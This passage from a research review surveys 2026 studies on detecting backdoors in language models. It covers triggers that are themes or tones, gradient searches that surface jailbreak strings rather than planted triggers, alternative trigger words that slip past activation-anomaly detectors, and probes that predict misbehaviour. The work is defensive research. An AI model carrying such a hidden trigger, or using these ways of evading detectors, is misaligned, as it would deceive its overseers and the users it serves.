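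The approach depends on the model generating the poisoned text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book that would not have activated the hidden behaviour. This trigger is a theme and a tone, so the model may have no single string to repeat. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes triggers as difficult to detect when they vary or depend on features of the text.

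A tester who finds a string that makes a model misbehave can't conclude that someone planted it, because the search may have uncovered a different weakness. In *ToxScreen* (2026), three methods that used gradients to search for triggers found general-purpose jailbreak strings but never the planted triggers. Ranking candidate strings by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective.

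Finding the original trigger may not be enough to block the attack either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could also activate the backdoors it studied. Adding a trigger to a harmful request moved the model's internal representation of the request towards its representations of harmless prompts. A detector that flags only unusual activations could easily miss such an input.

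A probe trained to predict the model's behaviour may still work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites linear probes that detected when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some had learned from general pairs of contrasting examples that didn't contain the trigger. The models came from controlled experiments, so the result may not hold for a backdoor an attacker designed to evade probes.
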